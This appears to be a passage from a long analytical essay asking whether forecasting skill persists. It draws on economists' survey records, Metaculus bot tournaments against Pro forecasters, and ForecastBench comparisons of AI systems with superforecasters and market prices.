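Forecasters may differ in skill more than that conclusion suggests. In the last row, the forecaster at the top 25% position scores 0.73, about 13% below the middle of the range that luck gives. The real score is also better than the whole range for current inflation and for both year-ahead forecasts, by between 5% and 10% of the middle value. Removing the worst fifth also biases the test towards finding equal skill, because some of those people were only unlucky. If everyone were equally good, removing the unluckiest would leave the real scores less spread out than the shuffled ones, so an equal spread is a sign of some lasting differences.

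The small number of forecasts also limits what the test can detect. If squared errors are scaled to average 1 and errors follow a bell curve, luck gives one quarter's score a standard deviation of about 1.4. Someone whose squared errors are 20% smaller than average would have an expected score of 0.8, but luck would typically move their average score over 20 forecasts by about 0.3. The 20% advantage would reach two standard deviations after about 200 quarters, or 50 years.

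### Europe, and a reversal

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, applied the shuffling test to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2018. At first the test seemed to reveal both good and bad forecasters. But the survey is quarterly and asks about the year ahead, so consecutive forecasts overlap. Forecasts made in January and April, for example, cover nine of the same months, and an unexpected slump can affect four forecasts in a row. Someone who happened to be gloomy at the time then gets credit four times for one piece of luck. Shuffling each quarter separately breaks up these streaks, so the simulated scores vary too little and luck looks like skill.

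Meyler dealt with this by splitting the surveys into sets whose forecasts don't overlap. The best forecasters then did no better than luck would explain, and the European survey had no equivalent of the US survey's very bad forecasters. Across all variables and horizons, the average of everyone's forecasts did best. However, in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, Rich and Tracy (2024) point out that splitting the surveys dramatically reduces the test's chance of detecting a real difference. Each set contains only one survey a year, or about 20 over the whole period.

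Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, kept all the surveys and changed the simulation instead. They resampled all of a quarter's errors together, which preserves the links between forecasters and between one quarter and the next. Applying this method to the US survey, they found convincing evidence that some individuals are better than others, reversing the conclusion of D'Agostino and colleagues. The differences appeared across the whole field, not just at the top or bottom. Rich and Tracy used the same method on the European survey and also strongly rejected equal ability.

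### Good in calm times, or good in a crisis

Differences between forecasters can be real and still not produce a stable ranking. Rich and Tracy took forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2018, by people who had each supplied at least 50 forecasts. That left between 21 and 34 people, depending on the variable and horizon. For each person they fitted a line:

own error = α + β × average error of all forecasters.

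The average error is small in calm periods and large in volatile ones, so β measures how much a person's error grows when forecasting gets harder. People who were better in all conditions would have a low α and a low β, but few had both. Most had either a low α and a high β, making them relatively good in calm periods, or a high α and a low β, making them relatively good in volatile ones.

The rankings therefore change with economic conditions. For forecasts of growth a year ahead, Rich and Tracy compared a forecaster who did relatively well in calm periods with one who did relatively well in hard ones. The two had the same expected error when the average error was 0.83 percentage points. The average error was below that level about 59% of the time, when the first forecaster was expected to do better, and above it 41% of the time, when the second was. Most of the 33 forecasters changed rank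 as conditions became harder, and some moved from one end of the ranking to the other. A ranking based on a run of quiet years could therefore put the wrong people at the top just before a crisis. The pattern is hard to exploit because that requires knowing in advance whether the next year will be calm.

The choice of score also affects these rankings. The shuffling test divides each forecaster's squared error by the average, which treats calm and volatile periods unequally. A forecaster whose squared error is four times the average scores 4, which is 3 worse than typical, while one whose squared error is a quarter of the average scores 0.25, only 0.75 better. One bad miss in a quiet quarter can therefore cancel out several excellent forecasts in a recession.

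Shared shocks also hide skill because the best score can go to whoever happened to lean in the direction of the shock. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. If growth is 2%, the middle forecaster is clearly the best. If a crisis cuts growth to −3%, the squared errors are about 20, 25 and 30, and the most pessimistic forecaster comes top without having foreseen the crisis. The middle forecaster may have read the evidence perfectly and still gets an average score. In many quarters of the US survey, almost all the errors were in the same direction.

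Rich and Tracy also checked whether people who did well at one forecasting task did well at another. For single-number forecasts, the correlations between tasks were typically 0.2 to 0.4. The survey also asks for the probability of each of several ranges, such as growth between 1% and 1.5%, and there the correlations were 0.7 to 0.8. Between inflation forecasts one and two years ahead, for example, the correlation was 0.43 for single numbers and 0.77 for probabilities. The reason may be that people have stable habits in how much uncertainty they express, and a habit of overconfidence lowers their score on every question. But these correlations compare tasks over the same years, when the same shocks affect both, so they probably overstate how well a record would predict the next few years.

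In this survey, economists whose forecasts were furthest from the average tended to be less accurate, whereas Clement and Tse found that bold stock analysts were more accurate. Part of the reason may be that an analyst can learn something about one company that others have missed, while everyone sees much the same data on the whole economy. The European survey is also anonymous, so its members have no reputation to protect by herding. They disagree because they think differently, and doing so doesn't require the confidence to take a career risk.

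Identifying which forecasters are skilled is harder than showing that some are. Clements (2024), in *Survey expectations and adjustments for multiple testing*, explains that testing 20 forecasters separately at the 5% level gives a better-than-even chance of at least one false positive, even if none of them is unusual. For 33 forecasters, the chance is 82% if the tests are independent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. When Clements tested whether forecasters used the available information efficiently in their short-term forecasts, about half seemed to fail, but only about one in six did after a correction of this kind.

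Correcting for multiple tests also makes real skill harder to find. A forecaster whose advantage is large enough to be detected 80% of the time in a single test would be detected only about 36% of the time after a correction for 33 tests. A less strict method limits the share of false positives among the forecasters it picks out, rather than trying to avoid any. That suits a central bank that wants to give more weight to a group of good forecasters and can tolerate a few mistakes, but it is less suitable for choosing a single person to trust.

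Stock analysts are easier to tell apart than economists, partly because they get more feedback. An analyst who follows 15 companies is judged on 15 annual results a year, and many of the surprises affect only one company. An economist is judged on four quarterly growth figures a year, and a recession affects all of them, as well as other economists' forecasts. This may be why a single year's record was enough to show persistence in earnings forecasts, while detecting differences among economists took decades of surveys and a better simulation.

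## AI forecasters from season to season

An economist in a quarterly survey may need fifty years of forecasts to show a modest advantage, while an AI forecaster, or bot, can answer 300 tournament questions in four months. Skill should therefore be much easier to detect in bots, but the bot that enters the next season is often a different forecaster under the same name. FutureEval, a series of bot tournaments that the forecasting platform Metaculus has run since the third quarter of 2024, illustrates both points.

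### Bots against Pro forecasters

In spring 2026, 173 bots, about a third of them Metaculus's own, forecast on 297 questions that later resolved, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes. As a benchmark, ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus hires for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus picked at random. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts.

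Metaculus ranks the bots by peer score, which measures a forecaster against the others on the same question, with zero as the average. To compare the bots with the Pros, it forms a team from each side, combines each team's forecasts (by taking the median, on yes/no questions) and scores every question as

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it).

Suppose the Pros forecast 70% and the bots forecast 60%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, the bots lose an average of 2.2 points on such questions. The season's result is the paired difference, which is the difference between the two sides' scores on each question, averaged over all questions.

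Since the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus has formed the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on those questions can't inflate the team's score against the Pros. Before 2025, it used a more complicated method.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
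| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6, implied by the p-values |

The first four scores have no clear trend, and Metaculus points out that a constant −15 would fit all of them. The rise after that is real, since the gap between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors. A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the rise, because the bots' scores improved on every question type, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes/no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple choice and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numbers. The bot team had typically given the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and by spring 2026 it gave about 1% less.

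*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap and 0.784 for the change since spring. Both imply a standard error of a little over 3 points, so the summer result is compatible with a clear lead for either side.

Individual Pros' lead over the bots has shrunk more than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on the shared questions. In summer, only four did, although 274 bots entered, and a larger field makes it more likely that some bot will finish high by luck. The spring result is decent evidence that human skill persists, because Metaculus had picked the Pros on their past records. But the Pros could see each other's forecasts, so each one's score partly reflects the work of the other nine, as in the Good Judgment Project's elite teams.

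The team's members can change every season, so its scores can't show whether any particular bot has lasting skill. A higher score means only that this season's best bots came closer to the Pros than an earlier season's did.

### The same bots on different questions

Metaculus's spring report doesn't give the correlation between bots' scores in successive seasons, but its results can be used to compare bots' scores on two sets of questions within one season. Six of the ten bots that made the team on the 198 bot-only questions were also among the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions. If scores on the two sets were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one bot to do both. If scores follow a bell curve, six out of ten corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. But ten bots are a small sample, and a correlation of 0.75 would give four or five repeats on average, so six would not be surprising.

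Part of this persistence comes from how consistently bots answer questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so even an accurate bot falls behind if it leaves questions unanswered. One bot came 41st after answering only 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Weak entrants also raise the correlation, just as careless players do in fantasy football.

The results can separate the leading group of bots from the rest of the field, but they give little evidence of which bots in that group are best. The top ten bots' average scores over the whole season ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and luck alone gives each average a standard deviation of about 2.2. A bot called manticAI, for instance, came fourth over the season but only ninth among the bots on the shared questions.

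### Metaculus's own bots

Most of the bots that Metaculus itself enters share a prompt of about 30 lines. Each uses a different language model, reads a news summary, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The prompt has hardly changed since 2024, and Metaculus doesn't change the bots during a season, so they are the closest thing in the tournaments to a constant forecaster. The table shows the best place any of them reached in each season. All the models it names are from OpenAI.

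| Season | Metaculus's best bot | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | A modified bot that ran its own searches | 10th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

A different bot came out best each time, so this is not the record of one forecaster who was reliably excellent for a year and then declined, though it looks like one. Metaculus could identify the best bot only after the questions had resolved. It had 42 bots of its own in the second quarter of 2025 and 65 in spring 2026, so the best of them always had some luck.

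Wilson and Bash report, however, that the GPT-4o bot fell from fourth place in the third quarter of 2024 to 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Luck may have helped it to fourth place, and the tournament had just introduced numerical and multiple-choice questions, which the bot had never faced. Its rivals had also improved.

The o3 bot shows the effect of better rivals more clearly. In the second quarter of 2025 it was the clear winner among Metaculus's own bots and second in the whole tournament. Two seasons later it was still fourth of Metaculus's 65 bots, with an average of 8.5 against the leader's 11.3, a difference small enough to be luck, but it had dropped out of the top 20 in the whole field. Most of that fall must have been due to better bots from other people, because the o3 bot had barely changed and had remained competitive with newer models using the same prompt.

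### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions a season whose entrants are mostly people. A bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model entered two seasons in a row, placing 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 in the fall. Most entrants answer only a few questions, which makes these ranks look better than they are. Among forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was 37th of 51 and then 23rd of 42. That put it in the middle or lower half of this group both times, and luck could easily produce an improvement of that size.

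Independent developers' bots have done better. In spring 2026, people took the top two places, and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the spring top ten with the interim summer standings in early July. Two people, benshindel and MarcosO, and two bots, manticAI and laertes, were in the top ten both times. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's two bots, had dropped to 40th.

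Four repeats out of ten suggest, but do not prove, that the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions differed in skill. If those 54 were equally good and all came back, about two would repeat by luck, and four or more would do so about 7% of the time. A lottery among all 1,130 spring entrants would produce only about 0.1 repeats on average, but that comparison is less suitable because so few of them answered most of the questions.

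*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, eight days before the next Cup opened, laertes was first with 661 points and benshindel second with 621. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places. The standings were not final. Neighbouring places in the top five were 24 to 40 points apart, and a few questions could still close those gaps. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes recent tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

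The bot with the longest run is manticAI, which also came fourth in the fall 2025 Cup. It was in or near the top five in two of three seasons and in the top ten in the third. Suppose each Cup has about 50 committed forecasters, all equally good. The chance that a particular forecaster makes the top ten three times in a row is then 0.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about one in three. A streak chosen afterward because it was the most impressive is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than the same streak by a bot named in advance.

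Results also differ between contests held at the same time. In spring 2026, laertes did well enough on the bot-only questions to join the team that faced the Pros, but it finished outside the tournament's top ten. A few months later it was leading the Cup. The bot may have improved, or it may have been equally good throughout and had better luck on the Cup's fifty questions.

### Why a bot's second season may belong to a different forecaster

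The skill-plus-luck model assumes that skill stays the same, which is only roughly true of people and can be false for a bot within weeks. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during the season, and the bot that won in the second quarter of 2025 moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, both Anthropic models. A bot's record for one season can therefore be an average over several versions that may differ in skill. After spring 2026, Metaculus surveyed developers on how many versions of their main bot had made live forecasts. Those who used more versions scored slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.12 and could easily be chance.

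An unchanged bot's skill doesn't stay constant either. A language model is trained on text that ends at some date, and its background knowledge becomes less useful for questions further beyond that date. Metaculus, in a summary of eleven of its own analyses, cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark that tests models on questions drawn from the news. Over four years, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true/false questions and by 11.3% on multiple choice. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The test used events that had already happened, and a tournament bot with good search tools would probably lose less accuracy.

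The larger problem for a frozen bot is that its rivals improve, because a peer score measures it against them. Metaculus estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month. If the whole field improved at that rate, an unchanged bot would lose 3.6 points over a four-month season. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9, and losing 3.6 points would have put it about sixth among that season's ten leaders. After a year, the loss would be nearly 11 points, enough to take any of the ten out of the top group.

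The human benchmark changes too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, improved forecasters' accuracy by 24–28%. Pros who use newer models presumably forecast better than they would alone, so a bot that performs as well as they do has matched people with AI help.

All of this lowers the correlation between bots' results from one season to the next. A low correlation therefore would not prove that the first season's ranking was mostly luck, because the ranking may have been accurate and then gone out of date. A high correlation could mean that the same developers kept upgrading their bots quickly enough to stay ahead.

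### Model, software and developer

A bot's results depend on the model, the software around it and the person or company that maintains both, and any one of these can stay the same while the others change.

Even the name of a model doesn't fully identify the forecaster. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The version with more reasoning won all eight comparisons. This would happen by chance 0.4% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the version with more reasoning averaged 11.3 and the other averaged 4.6, a wider gap than the one between the first and tenth bots in the tournament.

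The software built around the model has become more important since the first seasons. Metaculus reported that even in the first quarter of 2025, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and its smaller version came 8th, while Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot came 44th. By fall 2025, the five best bots with elaborate software were beating a plain-prompt bot by 5 to 11 points a question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Metaculus chose the five best bots using the same scores it used to measure their lead, so their good luck counts toward the lead.

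It is much less certain which parts of the software help, and findings from one season often don't hold in the next. After the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that AskNews, a news search service, was better for forecasting than its competitors. In a later study of the first two quarters and the fall of 2025, a different provider came out ahead each time, and none had a statistically significant or consistent advantage. In spring 2026, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search methods. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.5 points and the one using AskNews was just behind with 3.2, but the 95% interval for each was at least 7 points wide.

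Developers' habits show the same pattern. The table compares how strongly some of these habits correlated with bots' scores in Metaculus's two most recent developer surveys.

| Habit | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts, so that none is too close to 0 or 100% | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating historical frequencies explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
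| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Spending more hours on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The two strongest findings among the fall prize winners did not hold up in spring. The groups differ, since the spring figures cover about 40 bots that answered at least 100 questions, and a habit could help strong bots without helping weak ones. But regression to the mean is enough to explain most of the change, because a survey that tests dozens of habits will usually find some correlations by chance. In spring, four of 33 features passed the usual 5% test, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none was significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Checking similar past questions or markets stood out in both seasons and may be the most reliable of these findings.

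Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation of any single feature in spring, at 0.42. Nine of the ten highest-scoring developers outside Metaculus who answered the survey used it this way, so the model can't explain the differences among those nine. Next season the leaders will probably all use a newer model.

Persistence in a developer is the closest equivalent to persistence in a human forecaster, though a stock analyst's brokerage firm may be a better comparison. The developer decides which model to use, when to replace it and what to fix, and these habits of judgment could outlast any version of the bot. The record of GreeneiBot2's developer is some evidence of this. The bot won the spring 2026 tournament, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that it came 9th of 2,975 in a forecasting contest where most of the entrants were people. Preseen's bots came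 second and fifth in the same spring tournament, but Preseen fell from third to 40th in the Cup, so a good developer can still have a poor season.

Money and time don't yet seem to give a developer a secure lead. Seven of the spring top ten were hobbyists, and in fall 2025 some of the ten best bots had taken under 40 hours to build while others had taken more than four months of full-time work. Careful maintenance may matter more than either. The maker of nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, has written that the bot lost 80 points on a single question through a mistake over units and about 150 by missing ten questions. Only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth that season. Avoiding such mistakes is a real and probably lasting skill, much like the diligence that kept some Good Judgment Project volunteers accurate, but it is only weak evidence of how well a bot judges probabilities.

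The kind of persistence that matters depends on what a user plans to rely on. A government office that installs one fixed version of a bot needs to know how well that version will forecast in later seasons. A company that subscribes to a forecasting service and gets each new version needs to know whether the developer will keep making good choices. Past leaderboard scores under a bot's name don't exactly measure either of these.

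Organisers could separate the two by asking the leading developers to enter a frozen copy of last season's bot beside the current one. Both would answer the same questions, so the paired difference in their scores would measure what the developer's changes had added. Comparing the frozen copies with the rest of the field, after allowing for regression to the mean, would show how quickly an unchanged bot falls in the rankings. The test would work only while AI companies kept the old model versions available.

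## AI forecasters against superforecasters and market prices

Metaculus's tournaments compare bots with hired Pros who answer the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has many more questions and compares AI systems with the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. But the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so any comparison with a newer AI system depends on a statistical adjustment. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The market price is a separate baseline, and most AI systems still do worse than it.

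### How ForecastBench ranks forecasters

Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from four sites where people bet on or forecast events. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

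Ten days before forecasts are due, the institute draws up the questions and records the market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that developers then get one day to submit forecasts. On the main leaderboard, developers may use any tools. The overall score is the plain average of a system's market score and its dataset score.

Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, and scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on 400 ForecastBench questions. To correct for this, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the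 day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01, so their adjusted score is −0.03, and one who said 70% gets +0.05. An adjusted score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the market.

Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores, with a model in which

score = forecaster's effect + question's difficulty + noise.

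The statistical model compares forecasters who answered none of the same questions through others who share some questions with each of them. Suppose superforecasters beat an old language model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.04 on questions from 2026. The new system then ranks 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. This works only if the old model was equally good both times. If its knowledge had gone out of date by 2026, the new system would look better than it is, so the institute stops using language models in this estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

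The adjustment worked well in the institute's own simulations. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis of the benchmark, that adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the simulated forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores and 0.81 for a peer score.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On a single question, someone who believes 70% would maximize their expected index by saying 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues had written that the index still rewards honest forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute later conceded was an error. The Brier Index and the Brier score give the same rankings.

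### How stable the rankings are

A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's analysis, after 50 days the stability of the market rankings levels off at a correlation of around 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. The two figures are consistent, since with normally distributed scores a correlation of 0.8 would keep 68% of the top quarter in place and 0.9 would keep 77%, compared with 25% by chance.

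The 70% is close to the share of superforecasters who kept their status, but staying in the top quarter is far easier than staying in the top 2%. Weak entrants also raise the correlation, as they do in the bot tournaments. The figures cover weeks rather than years.

A separate preliminary board lists systems once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. But by July, 17 entries on the preliminary board ranked above the superforecasters, too many for luck on a few entries to be a likely explanation.

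### The parity finding

In autumn 2025 the best AI system on the main leaderboard was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues projected from a linear trend that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026 the projected date had moved to spring 2027.

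Four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final answer. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first in the overall table.

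For each system, the institute's p-value is the chance of a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the superforecasters led Cassi by about a quarter of a standard error and the other three by about one.

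None of these leads is significant, but that is weak evidence that the true leads are zero. If the superforecasters were two standard errors better than a system, a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 36% of the time. The results make a large superforecaster advantage over Cassi unlikely, but one over xAI or Google DeepMind is still quite possible.

On market questions, Cassi was the first AI system from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters. In Dominus's figures from August, Cassi's adjusted market score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, a lead of about 0.005 for Cassi. The confidence intervals for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap. If the two were equally good, Cassi would still lead by at least 0.005 by chance about a third of the time.

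The institute acknowledged most of these limits. It had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

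Alexander (2026) has since made the claim stronger, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and citing the July post and results from the Metaculus Cup. The July post supports "equal" better than "beat", as does the Metaculus comparison with Pros, in which Wilson found no significant gap in summer 2026.

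### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It would lose money if clients decided that AI is just as good. Its objections may still be right, and the institute had already acknowledged some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although both teamwork and updating improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. On average, about eight of them answered each question, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI equals superforecasters at their best, but not to the narrower claim that AI equals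 the median of a few superforecasters who each made one forecast. A new round in which people again work alone would settle only the narrower claim.

The company also objects that the two sides answered different questions. Dominus checked how much this matters for market questions. The average AI system does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a group of questions with many such prices would make whoever answered it look better. The superforecasters' questions had more mid-range prices and fewer near 0 or 100%, but reweighting them to match the whole pool moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check doesn't cover dataset questions, where the comparison depends on the chain of older models.

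Good Judgment also argues that many market questions are dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. AI can look up climate data faster than people. Adjusting for difficulty removes part of this advantage, because traders can look up the same data and the price will reflect it.

Its most serious criticism is that AI systems copy the market. Entrants on the main leaderboard are allowed to use the recorded market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment says that nobody has examined whether the top systems of 2026 do the same.

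Dominus's reanalysis partly answers this. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Always submitting the recorded price would have earned a Brier Index of about 70.9 in August, and submitting the newer price from the due date would have earned 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Copying prices therefore can't explain Cassi's whole score, though Cassi may start from the price and adjust it, as a sensible human forecaster would.

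Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that AI lacks independent judgment. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting mentions heavy reliance on market trackers. The Fed sets rates about eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave the September 2025 cut a 100% probability when the market's was in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of, say, 92% improved the Brier score on that decision by 0.0064, but it would have led to the worst possible score of 1 if the Fed had not cut rates.

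### 527 entries against the price

Dominus tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, Dominus resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times to calculate a 95% interval for its adjusted score. Lower scores are better, so an interval entirely above zero means the entry did significantly worse than the market.

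The intervals show that 437 entries were clearly worse than the market. The other 90 might be as good as the market price. If all 90 were exactly as good, about two would still have intervals entirely better than the market's score by chance, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. Two entries had such intervals, Cassi and the superforecaster median.

Dominus corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/527, the next with 5% × 2/527, and so on. It counts every entry up to the last one that passes as significant. The best entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass by itself, but Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the market and 442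 were significantly worse. That is slightly more than the 437 without the correction, probably because the threshold loosens to about 4% when hundreds of entries pass.

The adjusted score uses the price on the due date as its benchmark, which is ten days newer than the price in the question file. This makes the test harder than Dominus suggests in describing the benchmark as the price that forecasters were shown. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better). Some of the 442 entries may therefore have done no worse than the price in their prompts. Still, most AI systems would have done better by submitting that price, since 75% of entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying it would have. For copying the newer price, the figure was 88%.

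The institute runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. Their typical Brier Index rose from 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to 68.1 with it. That is still below the 70.9 for simply copying the price.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters can be tested without a correction for multiple comparisons because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the beginning, whatever their score. It is much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it was leading, largely on the same questions that Dominus then tested. If 90 entries were all exactly as good as the market and their luck were independent, the best of them would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. The true chance is smaller, because entries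 share questions and often language models, but it isn't negligible.

The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, a sample of only 57 resolved market questions. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a lead that adds up to about one point of squared error over all 57 questions. If the market said 80% on something that didn't happen and the superforecasters said 30%, they would gain 0.55 on that question, so two such questions would account for their entire lead. The 57 market questions also make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, and 521 dataset results make up the other half, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset one.

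Brier Index scores from different dates are not comparable, even for the same forecaster. In April 2026 Good Judgment could cite a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions, but by August the score was 75.6, although neither the forecasts nor the adjusted score had changed. The institute calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score, and the newer questions were harder.

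### Matching experts, beating a price, adding to a price

Matching the superforecasters means scoring about the same on average as a particular group of people. Beating a price means scoring better than the market on the same questions. Adding information to a price means that combining the forecast with the price gives a better forecast than the price alone. A forecaster who beats the price also adds to it, because the combination can give the price zero weight, but a forecaster can add to a price without beating it.

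An AI system that forecasts worse than the market can still improve on the market's forecast when the two are averaged. Suppose the market's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the AI system's have one of 15, and the errors are independent. An average that gives the market 69% of the weight and the AI system 31% has errors with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, because the two often err in opposite directions. If the AI system had copied the market price, its score would equal the market's, but averaging the two would improve nothing.

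*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater with superforecasters and market prices. The system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it did slightly worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. The combined result matters most to investors, while the comparison with superforecasters is more relevant to people whose questions no market covers.

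Murphy compared several AI systems with a simple rule that uses no language model and submits the market price on market questions and the historical frequency on dataset questions. Cassi and xAI's Grok 4.20 did slightly better than this rule overall, but not significantly. Only Murphy's own system beat it significantly, and that advantage came mainly from dataset questions, where the rule is weak. On market questions, its lead over the price was not significant. The tests used questions from October and November 2025, so they don't cover the version of Cassi that led in July 2026. Murphy's system also answered its questions after the events, with imperfect filters to keep out later news.

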